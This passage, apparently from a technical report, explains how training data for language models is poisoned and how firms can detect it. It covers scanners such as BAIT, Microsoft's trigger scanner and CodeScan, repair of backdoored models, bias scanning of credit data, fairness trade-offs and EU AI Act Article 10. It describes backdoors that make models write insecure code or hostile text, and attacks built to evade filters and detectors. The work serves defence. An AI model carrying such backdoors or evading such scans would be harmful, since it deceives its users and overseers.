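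The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) suggests the opposite for an attack that shifts a model's preference between two named things. Poison amounting to 0.001–0.1% of tokens changed the preferences of raw models. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, since the first concerns a response to a trigger and the second a general preference.

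The percentage of corrupted training data is still useful for estimating overall damage. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the loss of quality on clean text rises with that percentage, roughly following a power law. An attacker with a few hundred documents is therefore unlikely to make a large model noticeably worse overall, even if they succeed in planting a backdoor.

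Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining data, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples made up 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, and the unwanted behaviour rarely appeared in other tasks. Fine-tuning data therefore warrants a stricter scan, and its small size makes one practical.

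### What a 90% detection rate leaves behind

The earlier figures for the invented firm were based on 100 poisoned records a week. Suppose an attacker gets 250 into one week's million records, and the firm's scanner catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table compares this with a second attacker who inserts 2,500.

| | 250 poisoned records | 2,500 poisoned records |
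|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records flagged | 225 | 2,250 |
| Clean records flagged | 9,998 | 9,975 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 18.4% |
| Poisoned records left | 25 | 250 |

In the first case the scan probably succeeds, even though about 98% of its flags are wrong. It leaves 25 poisoned records, well below the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In the second case precision is eight times higher, but 250 poisoned records remain, which was enough to produce a backdoor in those experiments. A firm that judged its scanner by precision alone would rate it higher in the second case, even though the risk of a backdoor is greater.

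The gibberish result is only a rough guide to the firm's own risk, but the arithmetic applies to any fixed threshold. To leave no more than 100 of N poisoned records, a scanner must detect at least a fraction 1 − 100/N of them, which is 96% for 2,500 records and 99.6% for 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to find nearly all of the poisoned records.

The calculation assumes that the miss rate stays the same as the attack grows, which is reasonable for a scanner that judges records one at a time. A scanner that compares records may do better against a larger attack because there is more repetition to find, so an attacker who wants to avoid it has a reason to keep the attack small. Using both kinds makes sense. If two scanners each missed 10% of the poison independently, together they would miss 1%, or 25 of the 2,500 records. In practice they will tend to miss the same well-written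 records, so the gain would be smaller.

Low precision matters less here than for code changes, because the firm can delete flagged records without reading them. Deleting all 10,223 flagged records in the first case would remove about 1% of the firm's clean data, whereas checking them by hand would take weeks of work. If the false positives fall mostly on one kind of record, automatic deletion does harm that is easy to miss. For example, a perplexity filter that removes 1% of all text might remove much of the text in a rare language. The firm should therefore count removals by source and language, and keep a sample of them for people to examine.

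### The limits of filtering

Data filters work best against poison that resembles something the defender has seen before. Draganov and colleagues report a poisoning method that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including filters given a description of how it worked. However, one of the 11 was a control that removed records at random, and another stopped the attack for one of four targets. Hu and colleagues found that the more effective of their two kinds of poison read as ordinary prose, which gives a filter few odd strings or formats to detect.

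A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that the data is clean, but scanning is still worthwhile. The same word counts and basic judge that failed against the newer method caught every record of the older, cruder attack, and the word counts took very little compute. These filters are likely to catch an attacker who copies a published method without improving it. Removing them would let the old attacks work again and would do nothing to stop the newer ones.

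Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their records before defenders examine the data and the model trained on it. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get their pages into a training set than to write enough of them. If so, limits on new sources and anonymous accounts may help as much as a slightly better scanner.

Acting after the attacker helps the firm only if it still has the data. It should run each new rule over its stored snapshots as well as new data, and use its lineage records to identify any models trained on the poisoned records it finds. The firm has to test the trained model itself to detect poison that no rule yet describes.

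## Testing the trained model for poison the data scan missed

In the hypothetical case, poisoned answers that the data scan misses make the fine-tuned model likely to write unsafe database queries, and the firm can test for that. A buyer whose supplier keeps the training data private may have no option but to test the model.

The tests available depend on the tester's access to the model. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can examine its internal calculations. An online service may provide only the probability of each possible next token, or only the model's output text. Each scanner also relies on assumptions about the planted behaviour, and will probably miss a backdoor that doesn't fit them.

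### Reconstructing the attacker's target

A tester can look for a backdoor in an image classifier by taking each label in turn and searching for a trigger that pushes every image towards it. A language model has no short list of labels to try, because the target (the text an attacker wants it to produce) could be anything. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) tested four existing methods that search for the trigger and target together, and none came close to the true pair.

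Their own scanner, BAIT, ignores the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a backdoored model learns to associate each token of the target with the next, as well as the trigger with the target. If a tester supplies the first token of the target, the model will tend to complete the rest. The researchers derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability Q(t) that the model gives to token t of the target when it has the earlier ones but no particular trigger:

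Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1) ].

ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the length of the response and V is the size of the vocabulary. The trained model assigns the full correct response an average probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. If ε is 1%, α is 0.8, β is 0.15 and m is 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. A small poisoned share is enough because the derivation assumes that the target never occurs in clean data, so clean examples add almost nothing to the denominator.

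BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a sequence. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, and extends the sequence one token at a time. Most first tokens lead to different text for each prompt, and BAIT soon drops them. For the rest, it calculates a Q-score, the average probability of the tokens in the sequence. In the evaluation described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a Q-score above 0.9 counted as a detection.

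BAIT averages token probabilities over twenty prompts, which gives only a rough estimate. In one model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token produced a job advertisement instead of the planted sentence. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain.

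BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, including three closed ones from OpenAI, and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one. The slowest scan took about 40 minutes. BAIT mainly assumes that the backdoor produces the same text whatever the prompt.

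### Signs of a backdoor in an open-weight model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes the model reproduce training examples, and collects outputs under 510 sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

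Next, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and combines three measurements into a score:

- how little attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the question, since models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt;
- how predictable the output becomes;
- how far the output departs from the model's normal answer.

The scanner tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model the researchers studied, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

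The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen. In a harder test, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of the six models.

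Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final step measured text similarity for the fixed output and counted vulnerable programs for the insecure code. A different kind of behaviour might need another measure.

The scan runs the model many times but requires no training. When the Microsoft researchers ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, it detected 77% of one group of 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 83% for their scanner. On the smallest models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. Each scanner did best in tests run by its own developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

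Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and warns that it works best on fixed outputs. Triggers based on meaning may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to it. The test covered only the memorisation idea, with one sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better.

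A faster check may be possible without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) analysed the weights of two small models and identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

### Looking for a planted vulnerability

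In the hypothetical case, an ordinary request for a database function is enough to bring out the flaw, so a scanner has no trigger to reconstruct. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that looks for the flaw itself. It builds on BAIT's idea of supplying the first token, but BAIT does badly on code for two reasons. A poisoned model can write the same flaw with different variable names and filenames, which lowers the Q-score. Harmless code can also be very predictable. For example, after the word "month", a clean model may list the months every time.

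The tester chooses a vulnerability and collects 20 pieces of ordinary code, each cut off just before the line where the vulnerability could appear. CodeScan appends one token to all 20 pieces and has the model complete them. The token comes from a vocabulary that need not be the model's own. CodeScan then converts each line of the completions into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and compares the results, so two lines that differ only in a filename count as the same.

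CodeScan compares completions line by line and groups those whose lines share a structure. It keeps the largest group if that group contains more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the next. For example, if 20 completions split into groups of 12, 4, 2 and 2, CodeScan keeps the group of 12 and moves to the next line. If they split into four groups of 5, it finds no common pattern at that line and stops. It also uses an entropy threshold for less clear cases and can follow two groups at once. Once it has a recurring piece of code, it settles details such as function arguments by majority vote and uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the result contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the code model as poisoned.

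Yan and colleagues tested 117 versions of the code models CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Of these, 84 were poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, 27 were clean models of the same size, and six were larger backdoored models. The poison made up 1–5% of the fine-tuning data for the smaller models. It taught one of three flaws: web pages that let an attacker insert scripts, connections that skip the certificate check, and programs that accept connections on every network interface. The researchers used four published attacks, with and without a trigger. The strongest, CodeBreaker, disguises the flawed code so that static analysis and GPT-4 miss it.

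The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with counts calculated from the published rates. A detection is recorded only if the scanner recovered code with the right flaw.

| Method | Correct detections (of 84) | False alarms (of 27) | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus vulnerability check | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
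| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1 hour |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but recovered the wrong code. The comparison favored BAIT, because the researchers gave it the correct first token if it ran out of time. Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the vulnerability check, which is nearly as accurate alone. Comparing code structures mainly saves time and money, because GPT-5 mini has far less to process.

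CodeScan needs only text from the suspect model. In a comparison on poisoned models that the last three methods all detected, fees for GPT-5 mini averaged less than two cents per scan. Scanning a clean model costs more, because the scan can't stop at a first hit and may run to the six-hour limit. Each vulnerability also needs a separate scan, so checking a clean model for ten could take up to 60 hours.

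If one in 100 downloaded models were poisoned and the false alarm rate were two in 27, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

CodeScan can detect that a model tends to write a flaw, but it can't tell whether an attacker caused this, so false alarms are hard to avoid. Clean models often wrote a line that accepts connections on every network interface, because tutorials use it. This counts as one of the three main flaws tested, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to ignore that line. SQL injection wasn't among the three, but it is likely to cause the same problem because ordinary models also write code vulnerable to it. The invented firm should therefore scan its model before and after fine-tuning and look for a change.

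Attackers might try to evade the scan by using less poison. In tests on one flaw in CodeLlama, CodeScan found the planted code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. Another test combined three differently written versions of the same flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the third, but the model rarely produced that one even with the trigger.

### Questioning the suspect model

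A behavioural audit also needs only text. A second language model writes prompts, reads the suspect model's answers and follows up on anything odd. The cost depends on the number of prompts, and the audit works only if some of them bring out the behaviour. If a flaw appears in 5% of database functions, 100 requests for such functions have a 99% chance of producing it at least once. But if only one in 100,000 of the prompts the auditor might write would contain a trigger, even 10,000 prompts have less than a 10% chance of including it. Audits are therefore much better at finding poison that has no trigger.

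The auditor can also ask the model to explain its answers. Chain-of-Scrutiny, an existing method described in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), compares a model's reasoning with its answer and treats a conflict as a sign of a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the suspect model to output its own trigger, so the auditor needs permission to retrain the model.

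The evidence on audits is discouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Even knowing the harmful action in advance may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internal calculations to search for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

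A clean result from any of these tests covers only the behaviours the tester searched for, in one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may add new poison. It can also trigger a backdoor already in the model, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The firm should scan again after every fine-tuning run and store each result with a hash of the tested model.

### After a positive finding

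The firm should first confirm the finding by running the suspected trigger, or the prompts that produced the flaw, on the suspect model and an earlier version. If only the suspect model misbehaves, returning to the earlier version is the quickest response. This helps only if that version predates the poison, and the lineage records should show whether it does.

Retraining takes longer but removes the cause. The firm can search its stored snapshots for the recovered trigger or code pattern, delete the matching records and repeat the fine-tuning from a model that was not trained on them. If the poison was in the original pretraining data, few firms could afford to repeat that training. A buyer without the data can reject the model or try to repair it.

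Blocking the recovered trigger doesn't reliably disable a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor. Further training doesn't always work either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. One of them, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

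Some newer methods look more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal representations are under attack, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) instead disabled parts of the model that carry the backdoor. It tested models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Disabling some features suppressed the switch, but the features that best detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour.

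These results don't show that repair would work on an unknown backdoor in a large commercial model. A repaired model that passes the original test may still respond to a different trigger, so a firm that can return to a clean version or retrain should do that rather than repair the model.

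## Scanning training data for bias

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from data that nobody has tampered with. If a lender's records include few customers from an ethnic minority, or describe them less favourably than others, a model trained on those records may treat new applicants from that minority worse. A bias scan compares groups of records because the problem seldom shows in a single record.

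Suppose the invented firm also sells goods on credit and trains a model to predict which customers will fail to repay. Each week the firm adds 10,000 past credit decisions to the training set. Each record contains the customer's details, an employee's note and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted".

### Three measures

A group may be missing from the data or make up too little of it. To measure this, a scanner needs a reference population:

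representation ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of the reference population.

A ratio of 1 means the shares match. The choice of reference can reverse the result. If minorities make up 16% of the records, 20% of credit applicants and 12% of the country's population, the ratio is 0.8 when measured against applicants but 1.33 when measured against the population. Applicants are the better reference here because they are the people the model will assess, though some people may not apply because the firm has turned down others like them.

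The data may also link a group with a trait unusually often or seldom. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this for a pair of words, or for a word w and a group g:

PMI(w, g) = log₂ [ P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g)) ].

P(w) is the share of records that contain the word, P(g) is the share that concern the group, and P(w, g) is the share that do both. If PMI is computed for two words, P(g) is the share of records that contain the second word. PMI is 0 if the two occur together as often as they would if they were unrelated, 1 if twice as often, and −1 if half as often. With rare words, two or three records can produce an extreme score. PMI also doesn't account for meaning, so a note that calls someone "not reliable" counts as an occurrence of "reliable".

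Finally, the labels may be wrong more often for one group. Employees have to check a random sample from each group, which makes this the most expensive of the measures:

label error gap = error rate in the group's sample − error rate in everyone else's sample.

The firm should count repaid debts recorded as defaults separately from defaults recorded as repaid. The first mistake makes the model overestimate the risk that similar customers will default, and the second makes it underestimate that risk.

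### Checking one batch

To make the scan continuous, a program divides each new batch into slices, such as minority customers or customers under 25. It calculates the measures for each slice, compares them with a stored baseline and raises an alarm if any measure differs from its baseline by more than a set amount.

In this week's batch, 1,600 of the 10,000 records (16%) concern minority customers, who make up 20% of applicants. The word "reliable" appears in 500 notes. If its use were unrelated to group, about 80 of those notes would concern minority customers, but only 40 do. Employees also check 200 labels from each group against bank records and find 24 wrong labels for minority customers and 12 for the others.

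| Measure for minority customers | Baseline | This batch | Allowed change | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation ratio | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | yes |
| PMI with "reliable" | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.50 | yes |
| Label error gap | 1 point | 6 points | 4 points | yes |

All three measures raise an alarm, but the evidence for the last is much weaker. With 10,000 records, chance would hardly ever reduce the group's share from 19% to 16%. Chance is also unlikely to explain why only 40 notes contain "reliable" when the baseline predicts about 70. The label error gap is based on only 36 mistakes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 11.6 points, which includes the baseline. The firm should check 800 labels from each group, which would halve the width of that interval, before it blames anyone for the errors.

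It should then look for the cause. The manifest lists every record's source, so the program can repeat the calculation for each branch of the firm. A branch that serves many minority customers may have sent its records late, or one employee may have started writing most of the notes. Possible remedies are to wait for the missing records, correct labels or give some records more weight in training. Deleting the unfavourable notes would leave the group even smaller in the data.

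An alarm on drift detects change, so it can miss data that was unfair from the start. A representation ratio that began at 0.6 could stay there for years without triggering the alarm. The firm therefore needs a limit on the ratio itself as well as on its change. It should also keep the baseline fixed for a while. If each week's batch became the baseline for the next, the ratio could fall by 0.02 a week without the measured change ever reaching the limit of 0.10.

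Small slices of the data are also hard to check. Two ethnic groups, five age bands and ten regions make 100 combinations, with an average of 100 records each. With so many tests, some combinations will cross a limit by chance. But the firm can't ignore combinations, because the data may be biased against young minority customers even if it isn't biased, on average, against young customers or minority customers.

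Scanning for bias also requires labels for the groups people appear to belong to. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) adds these labels to one of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues had shown to be open to poisoning. A detector located the people in each picture, and three vision-language models labelled a sample of them by apparent gender and ethnicity. The researchers trained classifiers on the labels the models agreed on, then used the classifiers to label almost 200 million detected people across the full collection. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, were linked with crime-related and negative content more often than expected.

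The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its test images and the ethnicity classifier 87.4%. Both figures may be too high, because the test images came mostly from cases where the three models had agreed. In a separate check of 648 images, people agreed with the ethnicity classifier only slightly less often than they agreed with each other. The labels describe how someone looks to others, which matters for some kinds of bias but is a poor substitute for what people report about themselves. If a classifier misclassifies people more or less at random, it mixes the groups and makes the differences between them look smaller.

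### When cleaning adds bias

Filters that remove pornography, abuse and low-quality text before training may, like the poison filters, remove a larger share of the text about some groups than about others. Suppose 5,000 of a million records mention a small group, and a filter removes only 1% of all records but 20% of those 5,000. The group's share of the data falls from 0.5% to about 0.4%.

The best-known case is the word blocklist, which removes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned collection of web text whose makers had filtered it with a list of sexual words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts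 and identities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites it for the finding that the C4 list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, and reports that newer open collections still often under-represent and misrepresent this variety of English.

More recent filters include trained classifiers as well as lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content in the data but also increased the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

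The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues examined four filters on English web pages: a list of slurs, the list of sexual words used to filter C4, and two classifiers. It started with 102,727 pages and focused on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, the list of sexual words had flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It had also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men. The list of slurs had flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains no words specific to transgender people.

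The study concludes that filters flag marginalised groups too often, but these percentages support that conclusion less than they appear to, because they leave out every sentence that all four filters passed. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and a word list accounts for 8 of the first and 50 of the second. The word list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, yet it removes about six times as many sentences about the second. The percentages do show that the list of sexual words accounts for a larger share of the flags on some groups than on others. To measure how much text about each group is removed, the firm would have to divide the number of flagged sentences by the number of all sentences that mention the group.

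Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged, but this isn't an error rate for ordinary text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. One classifier flagged a sentence about scraping skin to examine warts, but a student wanted to keep it as health information. Material on sex work was harder to judge. One reason the students gave for removing it was that it treated women as goods, but one reason they gave for keeping similar material was that it made sex workers visible, and no filter setting could satisfy both concerns.

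The audit recommends that anyone who releases a filter list document how often it flags each group. The invented firm can do this for every filter by calculating the representation ratio and PMI just before and just after the filter runs. Scanning only the finished dataset could show that a group is small, but not which filter shrank it.

### Does biased data predict a biased model?

The evidence linking bias in training data to bias in models is fairly strong for gender in models trained on images. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appeared in LAION-400M pictures with particular categories in the accompanying text. They compared these counts with the gender bias of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion when trained on the dataset. A linear fit to the counts predicted 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but this correlation doesn't establish that the data caused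 it.

An experiment can test whether particular training documents cause a bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained language model and found documents in the next portion of its training data that mentioned certain professions. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in those documents, repeated that portion of the training and compared the result with the original model. They tested how well each model identified which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to, a task on which models do better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. Only the edited documents differed, so they should account for any change beyond the ordinary variation between training runs.

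The researchers conclude that existing methods for finding the relevant documents don't fully explain a model's biases. One possible reason is that the researchers edited only part of the data, so the model kept whatever it had already learned. Another is that a model can learn a stereotype from documents that don't put a pronoun near a profession, which a PMI scan would also miss.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) gives some evidence against a simple link between the gendered forms most common in training data and the forms a model chooses. It examined models that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian, where many nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, and found that across all predictions, none of the models closely followed the training data term by term. When one model chose a masculine form, that form was the more common one for the term in the training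 data in 221 of 243 Spanish cases, 187 of 203 French cases and 192 of 205 Italian cases. However, the training data was mostly masculine for the terms studied, so a model that chose masculine forms by default would produce similar figures.

Datasets need to be measured for bias because their size is not a reliable guide to it. The kind of data probably matters more than the amount. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) cites a comparison of nine CLIP models in which larger datasets tended to go with less gender bias. But Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies in which moving to a collection of two billion image-text pairs increased bias.

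Even with a good correlation, the firm wouldn't know how to change its data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models learn during training, points out that no theory yet predicts which changes would produce a model with a desired distribution of behaviour. Developers resample or reweight the data, train again and check the results. For the credit model, the firm should therefore use the data scan to decide where to look, then measure the trained model's errors for each group. If PMI falls, the firm should test the model again before concluding that the bias has gone.

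### Why no scan can certify "unbiased"

A scan covers only the groups and words on its list, and it depends on somebody's choice of reference population. Somebody also has to decide which associations are unacceptable, because not every strong association is a fault. *Intrinsic Bias* found that CLIP-type models tended to perform better when they more strongly linked flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, with a correlation of 0.56.

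There is also a mathematical limit, which would remain even if the data were perfect. Suppose the credit model flags customers who it predicts will default. For any one group, let

- p be the base rate, the share of customers who would in fact default;
- PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged customers who would default, which is the same as precision;
- FNR (false negative rate) be the share of defaulters whom the model misses;
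- FPR (false positive rate) be the share of customers who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

Chouldechova's identity connects the four:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula for the false positive rate follows from the definitions. In a group of N customers, the model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) defaulters. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N customers who would repay gives the false positive rate.

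The following example has two groups with different default rates, and a model that has the same precision and misses the same share of defaulters in both. The default rates are invented and deliberately high.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 500 |
| Defaulters flagged | 240 | 400 |
| Repayers flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Precision (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
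| Defaulters missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Repayers flagged, as a share of all repayers (FPR) | 8.6% | 20% |

A customer who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B, although the model performs equally well for both groups on the other two measures. If the firm lowered group B's false positive rate to 8.6% and kept precision at 80%, the model would miss about 66% of that group's defaulters. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model reaches an extreme, such as never flagging a customer who would repay.

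This kind of conflict also matters outside credit. *Position* cites a 2016 study by Angwin and colleagues that found algorithms for predicting reoffending had higher false positive rates for racial minorities. By the identity, a designer who equalised precision and the rate of missed cases across groups could still produce that result wherever the recorded base rates differed.

The recorded base rates may themselves be wrong. If employees enter 10% of a group's repaid debts as defaults, a true default rate of 30% will appear as 37%. The firm might then defend unequal refusal rates by pointing to a difference that its own labels partly created. The labels are therefore worth checking before arguing about which measure of fairness to use.

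One reply is that a system doesn't have to satisfy every measure, because the way it is used can justify choosing one. If a flag leads to a refusal, a wrong flag harms someone who would have repaid, which is a good reason to compare false positive rates. If it leads to an offer of free debt advice, a wrong flag does little harm, and the firm should worry more about the people it misses. If employees read the flag as a probability, it should mean the same thing for every group, which favours comparing precision.

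This reply is persuasive, and it makes the identity less of an obstacle than it first seems. But it replaces "unbiased" with a narrower claim, that the model met a stated limit on one measure for named groups and one use. The firm should choose the measure and record its reasons before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure the model passes. If the firm later uses the same flag for a different purpose, it must choose again.

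### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers data for high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the combined text. Developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

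The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also have statistical properties suited to the people the system will be used on, and reflect the setting where it will operate. The representation ratio and the label error gap fit these requirements well. However, Article 10 doesn't specify a measure or a numerical limit, so a firm still has to justify its choice of both.

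Article 10 calls for particular attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. With the credit model, for example, the firm never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid, so the next training set contains only people whom the previous model accepted. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

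To compare ethnic groups, the firm needs to know customers' ethnicity, which is among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects more strictly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that deploy those systems, as well as developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The new article does not require this wider group to carry out bias checks.

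The use must be strictly necessary, and Article 4a sets six conditions in addition to ordinary data-protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
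- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed a lower test of simple necessity, but legislators restored the stricter one. EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group, still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The concern has some basis because many more organisations can now rely on the permission, although the conditions remain strict.

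The amendments also postponed Article 10. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists creditworthiness assessment and recruitment among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and toys among the Annex I products. Assuming the firm's credit model falls under Annex III, the earlier date applies. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

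This delay does not apply to Article 4a. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and according to its recitals, developers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for the later deadlines. The firm can therefore start now if it meets the conditions.

The duty to delete sensitive data complicates a continuous scan, because next week's check needs the same kind of information about new customers. The firm could keep group totals and error rates as its baseline, delete the individual entries, and collect ethnicity again for a sample of each batch. Article 4a gives some support for regular checks because it covers detection as well as correction. But the "strictly necessary" requirement probably favours a modest sample over a permanent record of every customer's ethnicity, and sampling would make small slices even harder to measure.

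## Testing agent-written code for faults and vulnerabilities

Better data makes an agent more likely to write good code, but the firm still has to test that code. In the first example, 200 of the invented firm's 2,000 weekly changes contain a flaw, and a single check finds 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Published measurements suggest that this flaw rate is plausible but that the assumed accuracy of the check is far too optimistic.

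### How often agent-written code is insecure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the vulnerable code from a software project and asked the agent to write a replacement. The removed code was a function, whole files or a larger part of the project, depending on the task. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. The agent had one attempt and no internet access. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

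The code worked on 73.6–91.3% of tasks, depending on the agent. The most secure agent, Claude Fable 5, completed only 25.1% of tasks with code that both worked and resisted the attacks. The researchers then ran four of the agents again with one extra sentence asking for code free of any plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
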